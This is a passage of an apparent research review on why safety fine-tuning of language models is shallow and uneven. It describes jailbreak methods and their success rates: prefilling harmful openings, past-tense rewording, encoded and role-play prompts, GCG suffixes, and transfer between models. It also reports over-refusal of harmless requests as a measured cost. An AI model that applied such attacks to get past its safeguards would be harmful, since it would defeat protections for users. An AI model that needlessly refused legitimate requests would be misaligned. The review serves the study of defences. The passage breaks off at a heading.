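Those later stages had other aims besides safety, but training aimed at safety also gave mixed results. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. The extra training raised the cost by 43% for an attack that rewrites its prompt after each failure, and by 16% for the attack using well-known tricks. But it made the model easier to break with the attack that uses the model's internal calculations, whose success rate rose from 36% of requests to 67%.

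## How deep safety fine-tuning goes, and what that implies for robustness

Whether extra safety training like Qwen3-4B's counts as "deeper" depends on which of three things people mean by the word. *Reach* is how far into a response the training changes what the model writes. *Breadth* is the range of phrasings and attacks the training covers. *Effort* is the data, time and money that went into it.

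A model can resist one kind of jailbreak and still be vulnerable to others. A company might train a model for a year to refuse every role-play prompt the company can find, and the model might still answer encoded requests or keep helping once its reply has started in a helpful tone.

### How far into a response the training reaches

A model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and chooses each one based on everything before it. A reply that opens with a refusal nearly always stays a refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed that the first few words can strongly affect whether a reply is harmful, even in pretrained models that have had no safety training. They gave 330 harmful requests to two such models, Meta's Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B, which gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4%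 of them. When the team began each reply with a short apology and refusal, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%.

Training could therefore make a model look safe by changing only how its replies begin. To find out whether developers' training had done this, Qi and colleagues compared the pretrained ("base") version of each model with its finished chat version. They took a harmful answer to each request, showed both versions the answer up to a certain point, and measured how differently the two versions predicted the next token. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

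*D*<sub>*k*</sub> = Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *P*<sub>chat</sub>(*v*) × log [*P*<sub>chat</sub>(*v*) / *P*<sub>base</sub>(*v*)]

*P*<sub>chat</sub>(*v*) is the chat version's probability that token number *k* is *v*, given the request and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. *P*<sub>base</sub>(*v*) is the same probability for the base version, and the sum runs over every possible token. Suppose a reply can open only with a refusal or with help, and the base version refuses 10% of the time and the chat version 99%. The divergence at that position is about 2.2. If the two versions assign the same probabilities to every token after a helpful opening, the divergence there is 0, and the training has changed only the opening.

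The real models came fairly close to this. In both families, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later in the answer. Qi and colleagues explain the danger by splitting up the probability of a harmful answer:

*P*(harmful answer) = *P*(its first token) × *P*(the rest, given its first token)

Safety training can push the probability of a harmful response to zero by lowering only the probability of its first token. The model then passes an ordinary test, but if someone gets it past that token, it responds as if it had no safety training.

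The usual training methods do little to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't write ones that start helping and then stop. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses, and once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it produces almost no harmful openings for the training to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that the later words of a refusal are easy to predict from its opening, so a model learns little from them even when it trains on the whole refusal.

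Qi and colleagues tested the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which gave almost no harmful answers to direct requests. When they began its response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

The weakness in Llama 2 and the first Gemma models has persisted in newer models. In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that Moonshot AI's model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and up to 99.4% under one fixed attack.

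### Teaching a model to stop partway

To extend the reach of the training, Qi and colleagues wrote examples in which a reply begins to answer a harmful request and then breaks off into a refusal. They trained the Llama 2 chat model further on 256 harmful requests, along with harmless ones, to minimise this loss:

loss = α × [−log *P*(refusal | harmful request, first *k* tokens of a harmful answer)] + (1 − α) × [−log *P*(helpful answer | harmless request)]

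This is the same weighted sum as in ordinary safety fine-tuning, except for the *k* harmful tokens. Half the time *k* was 0, which makes the example an ordinary refusal. Otherwise the team drew *k* at random from 1 to 100. They set α to 0.2. They took the helpful answers from the original model so that its normal behaviour would change as little as possible.

| Attack | Success rate before | Success rate after |
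|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on the same 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on the AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Unusual sampling settings, on the same 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

(Sampling settings control how much chance there is in the model's choice of tokens.)

The KL divergence also rose at later positions, as expected if the training now reached further. Usefulness fell only slightly. Judges preferred the original model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time, and the retrained model's answers 49.5% of the time. That comparison uses everyday requests, so it gives little evidence about whether the retrained model had begun to refuse harmless requests that look suspicious.

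The training helped most against the attack it resembled. GCG searches for a string of text that makes the model likely to begin its answer agreeably. After the retraining, an agreeable opening should no longer have been enough to get a harmful answer, yet GCG still succeeded on 18.4% of the requests. Shallow safety training can explain part of this vulnerability, but the retrained model evidently had other weaknesses.

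*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) extended the reach of safety training in another way, by applying preference training to three models in stages. It measured how strongly this training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, the suppression was 2.7 times as strong as with standard DPO. The models trained in stages were also more resistant to attacks that supplied the start of the reply.

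A model's internal state may signal that a response is harmful even when the model is deep into the response and continues it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the markers that normally introduce an assistant's reply, inserted them partway through responses, and examined the model's internal state at that point. The further a harmful response had run, the more clearly the state distinguished it from a harmless one. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the response. A defence can use these markers to catch a harmful answer that is already under way, so some of the protection that safety fine-tuning fails to provide later in a response may be recoverable without retraining.

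Tests that change only the opening of a reply can still overstate how far safety training reaches. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* argues that attackers can also insert harmful text in the middle of a response, where a model that resisted at the start may continue it.

### The range of attacks the training covers

Deeper safety fine-tuning doesn't help much if the model fails to detect that a request is harmful. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and much of the later research builds on them.

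Wei and colleagues call the first *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. For example, a harmless-looking instruction may make the model begin its reply with words that a refusal would very rarely follow. They tried this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests, and it worked on 22% of them (about seven), compared with 6% (about two) when the required opening was a neutral greeting. These counts are small, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but a similar test of instructions that restrict the wording of refusals found a difference in the same direction (25% against 0%).

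Competing objectives may also help to explain why safety fine-tuning mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. Wei and colleagues point out that the training objective of InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, penalises a model for moving away from its pretrained version. Changing only a few opening tokens makes the model safer while keeping that penalty small.

The other cause is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse, typically an unusual encoding. One encoding attack worked on 34% of the requests with GPT-4 and 3% with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's rate was lower because it usually failed to understand the request, not because it was better protected.

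Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve either problem and could make the second one worse, because safety training has to cover each new ability. They argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Safety training can cover such abilities, though. In Failure First's tests, GPT-5.2 decoded the encoded requests and refused them.

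Their results for Claude v1.3 show that a model can resist one kind of attack and remain vulnerable to others. Anthropic seems to have trained this model against harmful role play, and every role-play attack failed on it. AIM, the public prompt that several teams used in 2023, worked on none of the 32 requests with Claude, compared with 75% for GPT-4 and 97% for GPT-3.5. Claude also refused a harmless control request inside these prompts. But an attack that combined several simple techniques worked on 84% of the requests with Claude, and at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded for every request.

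A tester who tried only AIM would have concluded that Claude was almost perfectly robust and GPT-4 was not, but the strongest attacks worked about equally well on both. In a further test of 317 requests, at least one of the three best attacks worked for 99% of the requests on Claude and 96% on GPT-4.

These results are from 2023, and both companies have replaced the models many times since, but the explanation has held up better than the numbers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) presents new evidence for mismatched generalisation, using attacks that combine techniques a model can resist one at a time. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) offers a possible mechanism, based mainly on artificial data with some checks on Llama models. Inside the model, jailbreak prompts looked more like harmless requests than harmful ones, so they didn't trigger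 the refusals it had learned.

### Requests in the past tense

Encoded text is at least unusual in a prompt, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2025), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that a much smaller change, putting a harmful request in the past tense, could be enough to get an answer. They used GPT-3.5 to reword each of 100 harmful requests as a question about the past, up to 20 times, and counted a success if any rewording drew out a harmful answer.

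| Model | Direct request | Past tense, up to 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% |

The two columns are not quite comparable because they differ in the number of tries. With a single rewording, the success rate on GPT-4o was 57%, still far above 1%. The rate also depends on the judge. With GPT-4 as the judge, as in the table, GPT-4o's rate was 88%, but with Llama 3 70B it was 65%.

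These four models performed almost identically on direct requests. When the requests were rephrased in the past tense, the most vulnerable model gave harmful answers to more than three times as many as the least vulnerable. A high refusal rate on direct requests is therefore very weak evidence that a model's safety fine-tuning generalizes broadly.

Training R2D2 specifically to resist another attack, GCG, did not protect it against this one either. The model gave harmful answers to 98% of the requests, though it answered 23% of them even when asked directly.

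Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried old GCG strings, made for Vicuna, on two OpenAI models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the strings worked on 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% with GPT-4o, while past-tense questions worked on 47% and 65%. GPT-4o was therefore far more robust than GPT-3.5 Turbo to the old attack but less robust to the new one. The researchers see this as a sign that developers patch known attacks while new ones keep working. That is reasonable, although they don't show that the old strings worked on any earlier version of GPT-4o.

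The weakness was easy to fix, but the fix had a drawback. The researchers took 50 of the harmful requests, paired 394 past-tense versions of them with refusals, and used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on these pairs and ordinary conversations. They then tested the model on the other 50 requests.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense success rate | Harmless requests refused |
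|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The training worked on requests the model had never seen, which suggests that the model could easily learn to refuse harmful requests phrased in the past tense and that its original training had apparently not covered them. However, the version that blocked every past-tense attack also refused 22% of harmless requests, about seven times as many as before.

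The model may refuse more harmless requests than the test showed. The harmless test requests matched the harmful ones by topic but not by tense, so they would not show whether the model had also started refusing ordinary questions about history.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Past-tense questions may well fail on their successors, since developers have had time to add such examples to their training. That would fix this gap, but we would still know little about which other simple rewordings they have missed.

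### What more safety data buys

The UK AI Security Institute attributes robustness to investment, which is hard to check on commercial models. With a small open model, researchers can vary the training data and hold everything else fixed. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports such an experiment on Llama 2 7B.

The researchers collected jailbreak tactics from real conversations with chatbots and used them to write a large set of disguised requests, some harmful and some harmless. They then trained copies of the same pretrained model on general examples plus different kinds of safety data.

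| Safety data added | Harmful answers to direct requests | Harmful answers to disguised requests | Refusals of harmless disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Existing public safety datasets | 66.0% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| Direct requests, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised requests, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful requests only, direct and disguised | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
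| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

(The direct requests come from HarmBench.)

The copy trained only on direct requests gave harmful answers to 1.9% of direct requests, the lowest rate of any copy, but to 57.5% of the disguised ones. Anyone who chose the copy that best refused direct requests would have picked one of the easiest to jailbreak. All the copies started from the same model and no company's filters were involved, so this is unusually clean evidence that a difference in safety data alone can make one model much less robust than another.

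The figures for disguised requests make the best models look safer than they are, because the researchers produced the test requests the same way as the training data. On human-written jailbreaks from the separate Do Anything Now collection, the copy trained on all four kinds gave harmful answers 14.0% of the time, up from 1.7% on the researchers' own requests. That was still far below the 43.7% for the copy trained on direct requests alone.

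Needless refusals also depended on the training data. Training on harmful requests alone made the model refuse more than half of the harmless disguised ones, but adding harmless examples of the same kind reduced this to 1.6%. Broader safety training therefore need not make a model much less useful, although adding harmless examples does not always prevent needless refusals, as Wu and colleagues found with Qwen2.5-7B.

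More data helped, with diminishing returns. The first 2,000 safety examples made a substantial difference, but getting more than 95% of responses right across harmful and harmless requests took up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples. The existing public datasets hardly helped, and they left the model slightly worse on direct requests than it was with no safety data. The researchers suspect this is because those datasets were meant for preference training, where the preferred response only has to be better than the alternative, so a model that imitates the preferred responses may be copying mediocre ones.

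Llama 2 7B is small and old, and a company with a large safety team would not train a model this way today. But the experiment shows that the amount of effort put into safety fine-tuning is a poor guide to what it achieves.

### Reasoning models made by distillation

Safety training can also wear off when someone trains the model for another purpose. In January 2025, DeepSeek released several models made by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the output of another. It made one of them by training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which already had safety training, on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared this model with the original Llama model and OpenAI's o3-mini.

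| Share of safe responses | Llama 3.3 70B | The same model after distillation | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 70.1% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 80.9% |
| Running harmful code | 70.4% | 43.2% | 95.4% |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% |

The distilled model was less safe on all four tests. The gap on cyberattacks could be chance, since that test had only 377 requests, but the drop for harmful code is too large to be chance. When Zhou and colleagues asked 250 harmless questions, the distilled model fully answered 237 and the original 242. Distillation had therefore made the model worse at refusing harmful requests without making it any better at answering harmless ones.

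The change also varied by category. The original model was safer by more than 20 points in some categories, such as security risks, but the distilled model was safer by 11 points on hate and toxicity. The distilled model's unsafe answers also tended to be more useful to someone with bad intentions, so the drop in the refusal rate understates the added risk.

These tests used plain harmful requests, so they show a higher baseline rate rather than weaker resistance to jailbreaks. The comparison with o3-mini is also harder to interpret than the one with Llama, because o3-mini differs in developer, training and possibly filters.

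Zhou and colleagues suggest that the distillation may have accidentally damaged Llama's safety training. Qi and colleagues had already seen something similar when they trained Llama 2's chat model to summarise dialogues, a harmless task. Its rate of harmful answers to direct requests rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they repeated the training with a penalty for changing the first five tokens of a reply, the rate was only 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. This suggests that safety training is easy to lose when it mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, because later training only has to disturb those tokens.

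The same summarising task barely affected a Gemma model, whose rate went from 1.8% to 2.0%. But Gemma models were affected most in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), in which researchers trained models from several families to imitate a safer model's responses. They hoped this would make the models harder to jailbreak, but it made them easier to jailbreak. The researchers think Gemma's architecture explains why it did worst. But the families also differ in their pretraining and earlier safety training, and the summarising result makes it doubtful that Gemma models are fragile in general.

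The original developer's safety tests may therefore no longer apply to a model that someone else builds from its open weights. Llama 3.3 may have had patches that its distilled version lost, even though most of the work behind the two models was the same.

### Reasoning as a defence

Reasoning can make a model safer if the model uses it to consider safety. Zhou and colleagues noticed that R1 models refused requests when they considered whether the request was harmful and decided it was, but answered when they judged it acceptable or didn't consider harm at all.

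OpenAI had trained its first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, to reason about its usage policies, but past-tense questions still worked on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% to o1-preview. In the successful cases, the summary of the model's reasoning often described the request as potentially harmful, but the model answered because the question was about the past. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add that many answers were too general to be much use to an attacker, so the success rates probably exaggerate the harm.

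In *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), researchers trained models to use their reasoning to draft an answer privately and check it before replying. This should help with disguised requests, because a harmful answer can be easier to recognise than the request that produced it. Training on as few as 500 examples gave strong results against the three attacks the team tried at that size. Models trained this way on 63,000 examples resisted several attacks better than a model trained on 262,000 ordinary examples from a similar source. Adding more types of jailbreak to the training data improved resistance to attack methods not in the data.

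Some of these defences also protect a model further into its reply. *SafeThinker* (2026) describes a system that adjusts its protection to the apparent risk and can return a model to refusing even after an attacker has written the start of its reply. Existing defences weakened quickly as the attacker's text got longer. *SafeThinker* reports no successful attacks on Llama 3 8B and only a slight loss of usefulness.

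Several rival defences performed badly when applied to Qwen2.5, a more vulnerable model. The automated attack PAIR still succeeded 64% of the time against one of them, but never against SafeThinker. A company that copies a competitor's published defence may therefore get much less protection from it than the competitor did.

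## Why a prompt that works on one model works on another

Weak safety training can explain why a model is easy to jailbreak, but not why a particular prompt written for a different model works on it. Transfer, the success of a prompt on a model other than its original target, therefore needs a separate explanation.

In the 150 small models that Chang and colleagues trained, pretraining data strongly affected how often a model broke but hardly affected which prompts broke it. The data accounted for about half of the variation between models in how often they broke (49%, with an interval from 12% to 70%). Models from separate pretraining runs on the same data had a correlation of 0.811 in which prompts broke them, and this fell only to 0.779 when the data differed too.

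Chang and colleagues also took the prompts that broke one model at least nine times in ten and tested whether they broke a second model as reliably. The prompts did so in 75.0% of cases when the two models came from the same pretraining run, 60.9% when they shared only the data, and 58.7% when they shared neither. These rates may be too high, because the judge missed many refusals. The models also had the same architecture and safety training, whereas two companies' products probably have less in common.

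### Attacks made on open models

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that an attacker could prepare a jailbreak on open-weight models and use it on commercial ones. They introduced GCG, the automated method that later studies often used. They ran it on two families of open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and added the resulting strings of text to 388 harmful requests.

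| Target | Asked directly | Better of two strings made on Vicuna | String made on Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

(PaLM 2 had eight chances to answer each prompt, so its figures are somewhat inflated compared with the others.)

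The strings made on Vicuna almost never worked on Claude 1, but the string made on both families worked more than a third of the time. GPT-4 was slightly more vulnerable to the Vicuna strings. A model's robustness to transferred attacks therefore depends on which models were used to make them, and a tester with only the Vicuna strings would have greatly overestimated how robust Claude 1 was.

Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 did worst because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which made Vicuna something like a distilled copy of ChatGPT. This is plausible, but the table only partly supports it, because the Vicuna strings worked about equally well on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and nearly as well on PaLM 2, a Google model. In a further test, strings made on models trained on Claude's answers had the highest average success across a group of commercial models, but that average doesn't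 show whether Claude itself became easier to break.

Some of the differences may come from filters rather than training. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat interface seemed to filter requests before they reached the model, and filters probably also explain why ChatGPT jailbreaks failed on Bard and Bing Chat in the MASTERKEY tests.

### What it means to represent requests similarly

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested a more general version of the idea that related models share weaknesses. They published the study in 2026 as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They argue that a prompt transfers between models that represent requests in similar ways, and that transfer is therefore not just an accident of safety training.

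As a model reads a request, it turns the text into a long list of numbers, its internal state. These lists can differ in length between models, and the same position can mean different things, so instead of comparing the numbers directly, we compare which requests each model places close together. For example, if two models both place a question about baking bread close to questions about cakes and pastry, they represent those questions similarly.

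Angell and colleagues gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each one. They then calculated:

similarity = (neighbour pairs that both models have) / (neighbour pairs that at least one model has)

A score of 0.5 means the models share about 67 of the 100 neighbours on average. Two models that grouped instructions at random would share about one. Angell and colleagues used harmless instructions so that the score would not simply measure whether the models refused the same things.

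### How well strength and similarity predict transfer

The study covered 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers per prompt from each model. A judge scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

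A prompt's *strength* on a model is the average of its ten scores, and its *success* is the highest of them. A prompt that scores 0.9 once and 0 nine times has a success of 0.9 but a strength of 0.09.

They then asked how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted whether it would reach a success of at least 0.5 on another. They measured this with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the second model was stronger on the first model than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the second. An AUROC of 0.5 means strength predicts nothing, and 1 means it predicts perfectly.

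Strength always predicted transfer fairly well between very similar models, but only sometimes between less similar ones. The link with similarity was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but the study had only six of these, which make 15 pairs, and three of the six were successive versions of Llama 70B. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) said only that similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer. Models from the same family were usually more similar, and they may also share safety training, so the correlation alone can't show whether similarity or shared training explains the transfer.

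A high AUROC also doesn't mean that most prompts will work on the second model. Suppose 205 prompts break the first model and only the five strongest break the second. The AUROC is 1 because strength perfectly predicts which prompts will work, even though 200 of the 205 fail. AUROC is therefore useful for studying transfer separately from weak training, but someone replaying a patched prompt also needs to know how robust the second model is.

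Some techniques work better than others on nearly every model, and this must account for part of the prediction. Angell and colleagues found that persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than those based on ciphers, which a model may be unable to decode. When Chang and colleagues subtracted the general strength of each wrapper and the general difficulty of each request, the gap between the correlation for models from the same pretraining run and the correlation for models from separate runs rose from 0.210 to 0.525. Much of the similarity between separately trained models therefore comes from their weakness to the same strong wrappers.

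Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for what makes a GCG string strong. They averaged a model's internal states for harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result is the *refusal direction*, and a state further along it makes a refusal more likely. If *r* is this direction, the push of a string is:

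push = (state without the string) · *r* − (state with the string) · *r*

Researchers made 10,000 strings for each of four open-weight models. The strings that carried over well to new requests or to other models tended to have a large push. How similar two requests were in meaning mattered much less.

Strings made on Llama 3.2 also worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's strings did on Llama. Ball and colleagues describe Llama as the better aligned of the two, so this fits the competition result that attacks on robust models transfer best. But Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to break with its own strings, so its general weakness could explain the difference equally well.

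Attacks that change a model's internal state directly provide further evidence that similarity between models matters. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), such attacks broke the language models they targeted but failed on others. This makes sense if the models can all read the same text but each represents it differently internally. Attacks of this kind did transfer between models that read images when the models' internal states were arranged similarly enough.

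### Making one model more like another

Angell and colleagues also deliberately made models more similar to see whether transfer would follow. They trained a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in 5,120 refusals generated by the student, because without these the training destroyed its safeguards. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

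They did this with three pairs of models from different families. Similarity rose most when Qwen 2.5 14B learned from Gemma 2 27B, from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs.

After the training, prompts that were strong on the student worked more often on the teacher in all three pairs. With the fixed set of 10,329 prompts, the gains were small for the two smaller pairs. The team also ran GCG on each student before and after the training and tried the resulting strings on the teacher. According to Angell's talk, the improvement was marginal for the smallest pair, almost 50% for the next and even larger for the biggest.

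Angell and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's vulnerabilities. The results with the fixed prompts don't quite show this, because the teacher stayed the same and only the list of prompts that broke the student changed. Suppose ten prompts break the student and four of them also break the teacher, a transfer rate of 40%. If the student then learns to refuse five of the six that fail on the teacher, five prompts still break the student and four of those break the teacher. The transfer rate rises to 80%, even though the student has no new weakness.

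AIM, a public role-play prompt from 2023, worked very well on Qwen 2.5 7B and poorly on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, it began to refuse AIM prompts too, although the training included no jailbreaks. Angell reports this for AIM only and warns against drawing large conclusions from it.

The new GCG strings are better evidence that the weaknesses themselves became more alike, because GCG searched for whatever would break the retrained student. But if retraining made the student harder to break, GCG might have found stronger strings, which would work better on any model.

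### Whether a patched prompt survives on a similar model

If this account is right, a strong prompt should keep working on similar models whose developers haven't trained against it. The results for AIM fit this reasonably well. Angell says it was extremely effective on three to six of the 20 models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and apparently the Gemma 2 models, but not very strong on the rest. All 20 came out after AIM had become popular.

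However, we can't tell from the similarity between two models whether a developer has patched a prompt. A listener at Angell's talk pointed out that a model can have almost the same internal states before and after refusal training and still behave completely differently. Angell agreed that this was possible. So a patched model and its unpatched predecessor could have nearly identical internal states on harmless instructions, even though only the predecessor answers the old prompt.

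Similar training doesn't guarantee the same weaknesses either. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their models twice more with the same data and random seed. The correlation with the original was only slightly higher than for a run with a different seed (about 0.84 compared with 0.81). If one wrapper beat another by 10 to 20 points on a model, the order reversed 25.3% of the time on a separately pretrained model, but only 2.2% of the time on one from the same pretraining run. Old prompts should therefore be most likely to keep working on models built from the same downloaded weights, and less likely to work on a successor pretrained from scratch.

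An attack developed on one company's model can still work on another's. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (2026) reports that a technique first demonstrated on OpenAI's models worked in 80.0% of trials on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 89.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Plain requests worked in 3.4% and 0% of trials, respectively. Each figure comes from only 30 trials, but the differences are far too large to be chance. Transfer is usually less reliable. In *SoK* (2026), a review that compared many attacks, the one that transferred best succeeded about 43% of the time on average.

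A company that trains its model (the student) on the answers of a competitor's model (the teacher) may be especially exposed. The student could pick up the teacher's weaknesses, and when the competitor later patches a prompt, the fix wouldn't reach the student. This is only an inference. Angell and colleagues tested whether prompts that broke a student also broke its teacher, and Zou and colleagues likewise tested prompts from Vicuna, a student, on ChatGPT, its teacher. To support the inference, a study would need to test whether prompts that broke a teacher also break its student, using a teacher that was patched after the student was trained.

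The AIM result suggests that the timing of distillation could matter. A student trained on answers a teacher gave after being patched might pick up some of the teacher's resistance to the jailbreak, even if none of the answers concern jailbreaks. Researchers could test this with open-weight models by training one student on answers from before a patch and another on answers from after it, then trying the patched prompt on both. They would also need to measure how the students respond to direct harmful requests, since distillation can make a model less safe overall, as it did when DeepSeek trained Llama 3.3 on R1's reasoning.

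## Separating the model's training from the filters and access around it

The main objection to blaming uneven safety fine-tuning is that a commercial system may resist a prompt only because a filter caught it. Most comparisons of commercial systems are open to this objection. For example, FAR.AI's leaderboard tested each system as a whole, and Artificial Analysis' index removes filters only from open-weight models.

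The best way to separate the effects of a model's training from those of its filters is to test the same model with the filters on and then off. Outsiders can rarely do this with a closed model, so much of the evidence comes from DeepSeek, which publishes its weights and also runs filtered versions itself.

### One model with its filter on and off

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model, reports such a test. The company wrote 1,120 questions on 28 kinds of harm, half in Chinese and half in English, and randomly combined them with 2,232 jailbreak instructions. GPT-4o classified each reply as unsafe, safe or a refusal. DeepSeek scored R1 and its older V3 model with and without the filter it calls its risk control system.

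| System | Unsafe replies to direct questions | Unsafe replies under jailbreak | Refusals under jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
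| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

Under jailbreak prompts, R1 without the filter gave unsafe replies about seven times as often as o1. With the filter on, it gave them about a third as often. The filter made a bigger difference than any gap between the companies' systems, as the objection predicts.

But the filter also hid a difference between DeepSeek's own models. R1's rate of unsafe replies was 49.5 percentage points higher than V3's without the filter, but only 2 points higher with it. DeepSeek built both from the same pretrained model, so the large gap must come from later training. This is good evidence that later training can make one model far easier to jailbreak than another, although R1 and V3 differed in much more than their safety examples. Someone who compared only the filtered versions would have thought them about equally robust, and might then have downloaded R1, the weaker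 one.

DeepSeek concludes in the paper that open-weight models face worse jailbreak problems because people run them without filters, and it advises anyone building a service on these models to add filters. The paper's figures support this for R1 but not for Qwen2.5 72B, another open-weight model, which did about as well as GPT-4o. DeepSeek did not control the filters around the American models, and it presumes that o1 had a strict one. The table is therefore much more useful for comparing DeepSeek's models with each other than for ranking companies by their training.

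### Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek's filter faced a fixed collection of jailbreaks. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that attacks that adapt are harder to stop, based on tests of a version that DeepSeek released on 13 August 2026. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment from Concordia, a safety consultancy in Beijing. Concordia says that it designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the two agreed on the fee in advance. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that seven of the 36 evaluations tested resistance to attacks.

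Adaptive jailbreaks lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails (filters and similar protections around the model) raised its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points. The biggest gain was in biology, which fits the UK AI Security Institute's observation that some dangerous subjects are easier to block because they have few harmless uses.

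These ranges can't simply be subtracted, because the domain that lost the most may not be the one that gained the most. A domain that lost 65 points and regained 18.2 would still be about 47 points down, while one that lost 45 and regained 47.3 would have recovered completely. But the largest gain was smaller than the largest loss, so in at least one domain the guardrails probably restored only part of what the attacks had removed.

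Concordia also compared the August version with the one from April and found that safety had improved substantially. The August version had a much stronger tendency to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, though other models still did clearly better on that. DeepSeek paid for the assessment and had an interest in hearing about progress. However, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun AI, which took no funding or special access from the company, judged the newer V4.1 Flash model safer than earlier V4 models in several tests. Fangcun mostly studied how the model behaves as an agent, so this is only weak support for the claim that DeepSeek's models have become harder to jailbreak.

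In May, Struppek and colleagues jailbroke V4 Pro with a public prompt written for V3.2. Only the April version of V4 Pro was available then. Running the same prompt on the August weights would show whether DeepSeek had fixed this particular weakness.

### Comparing models without filters

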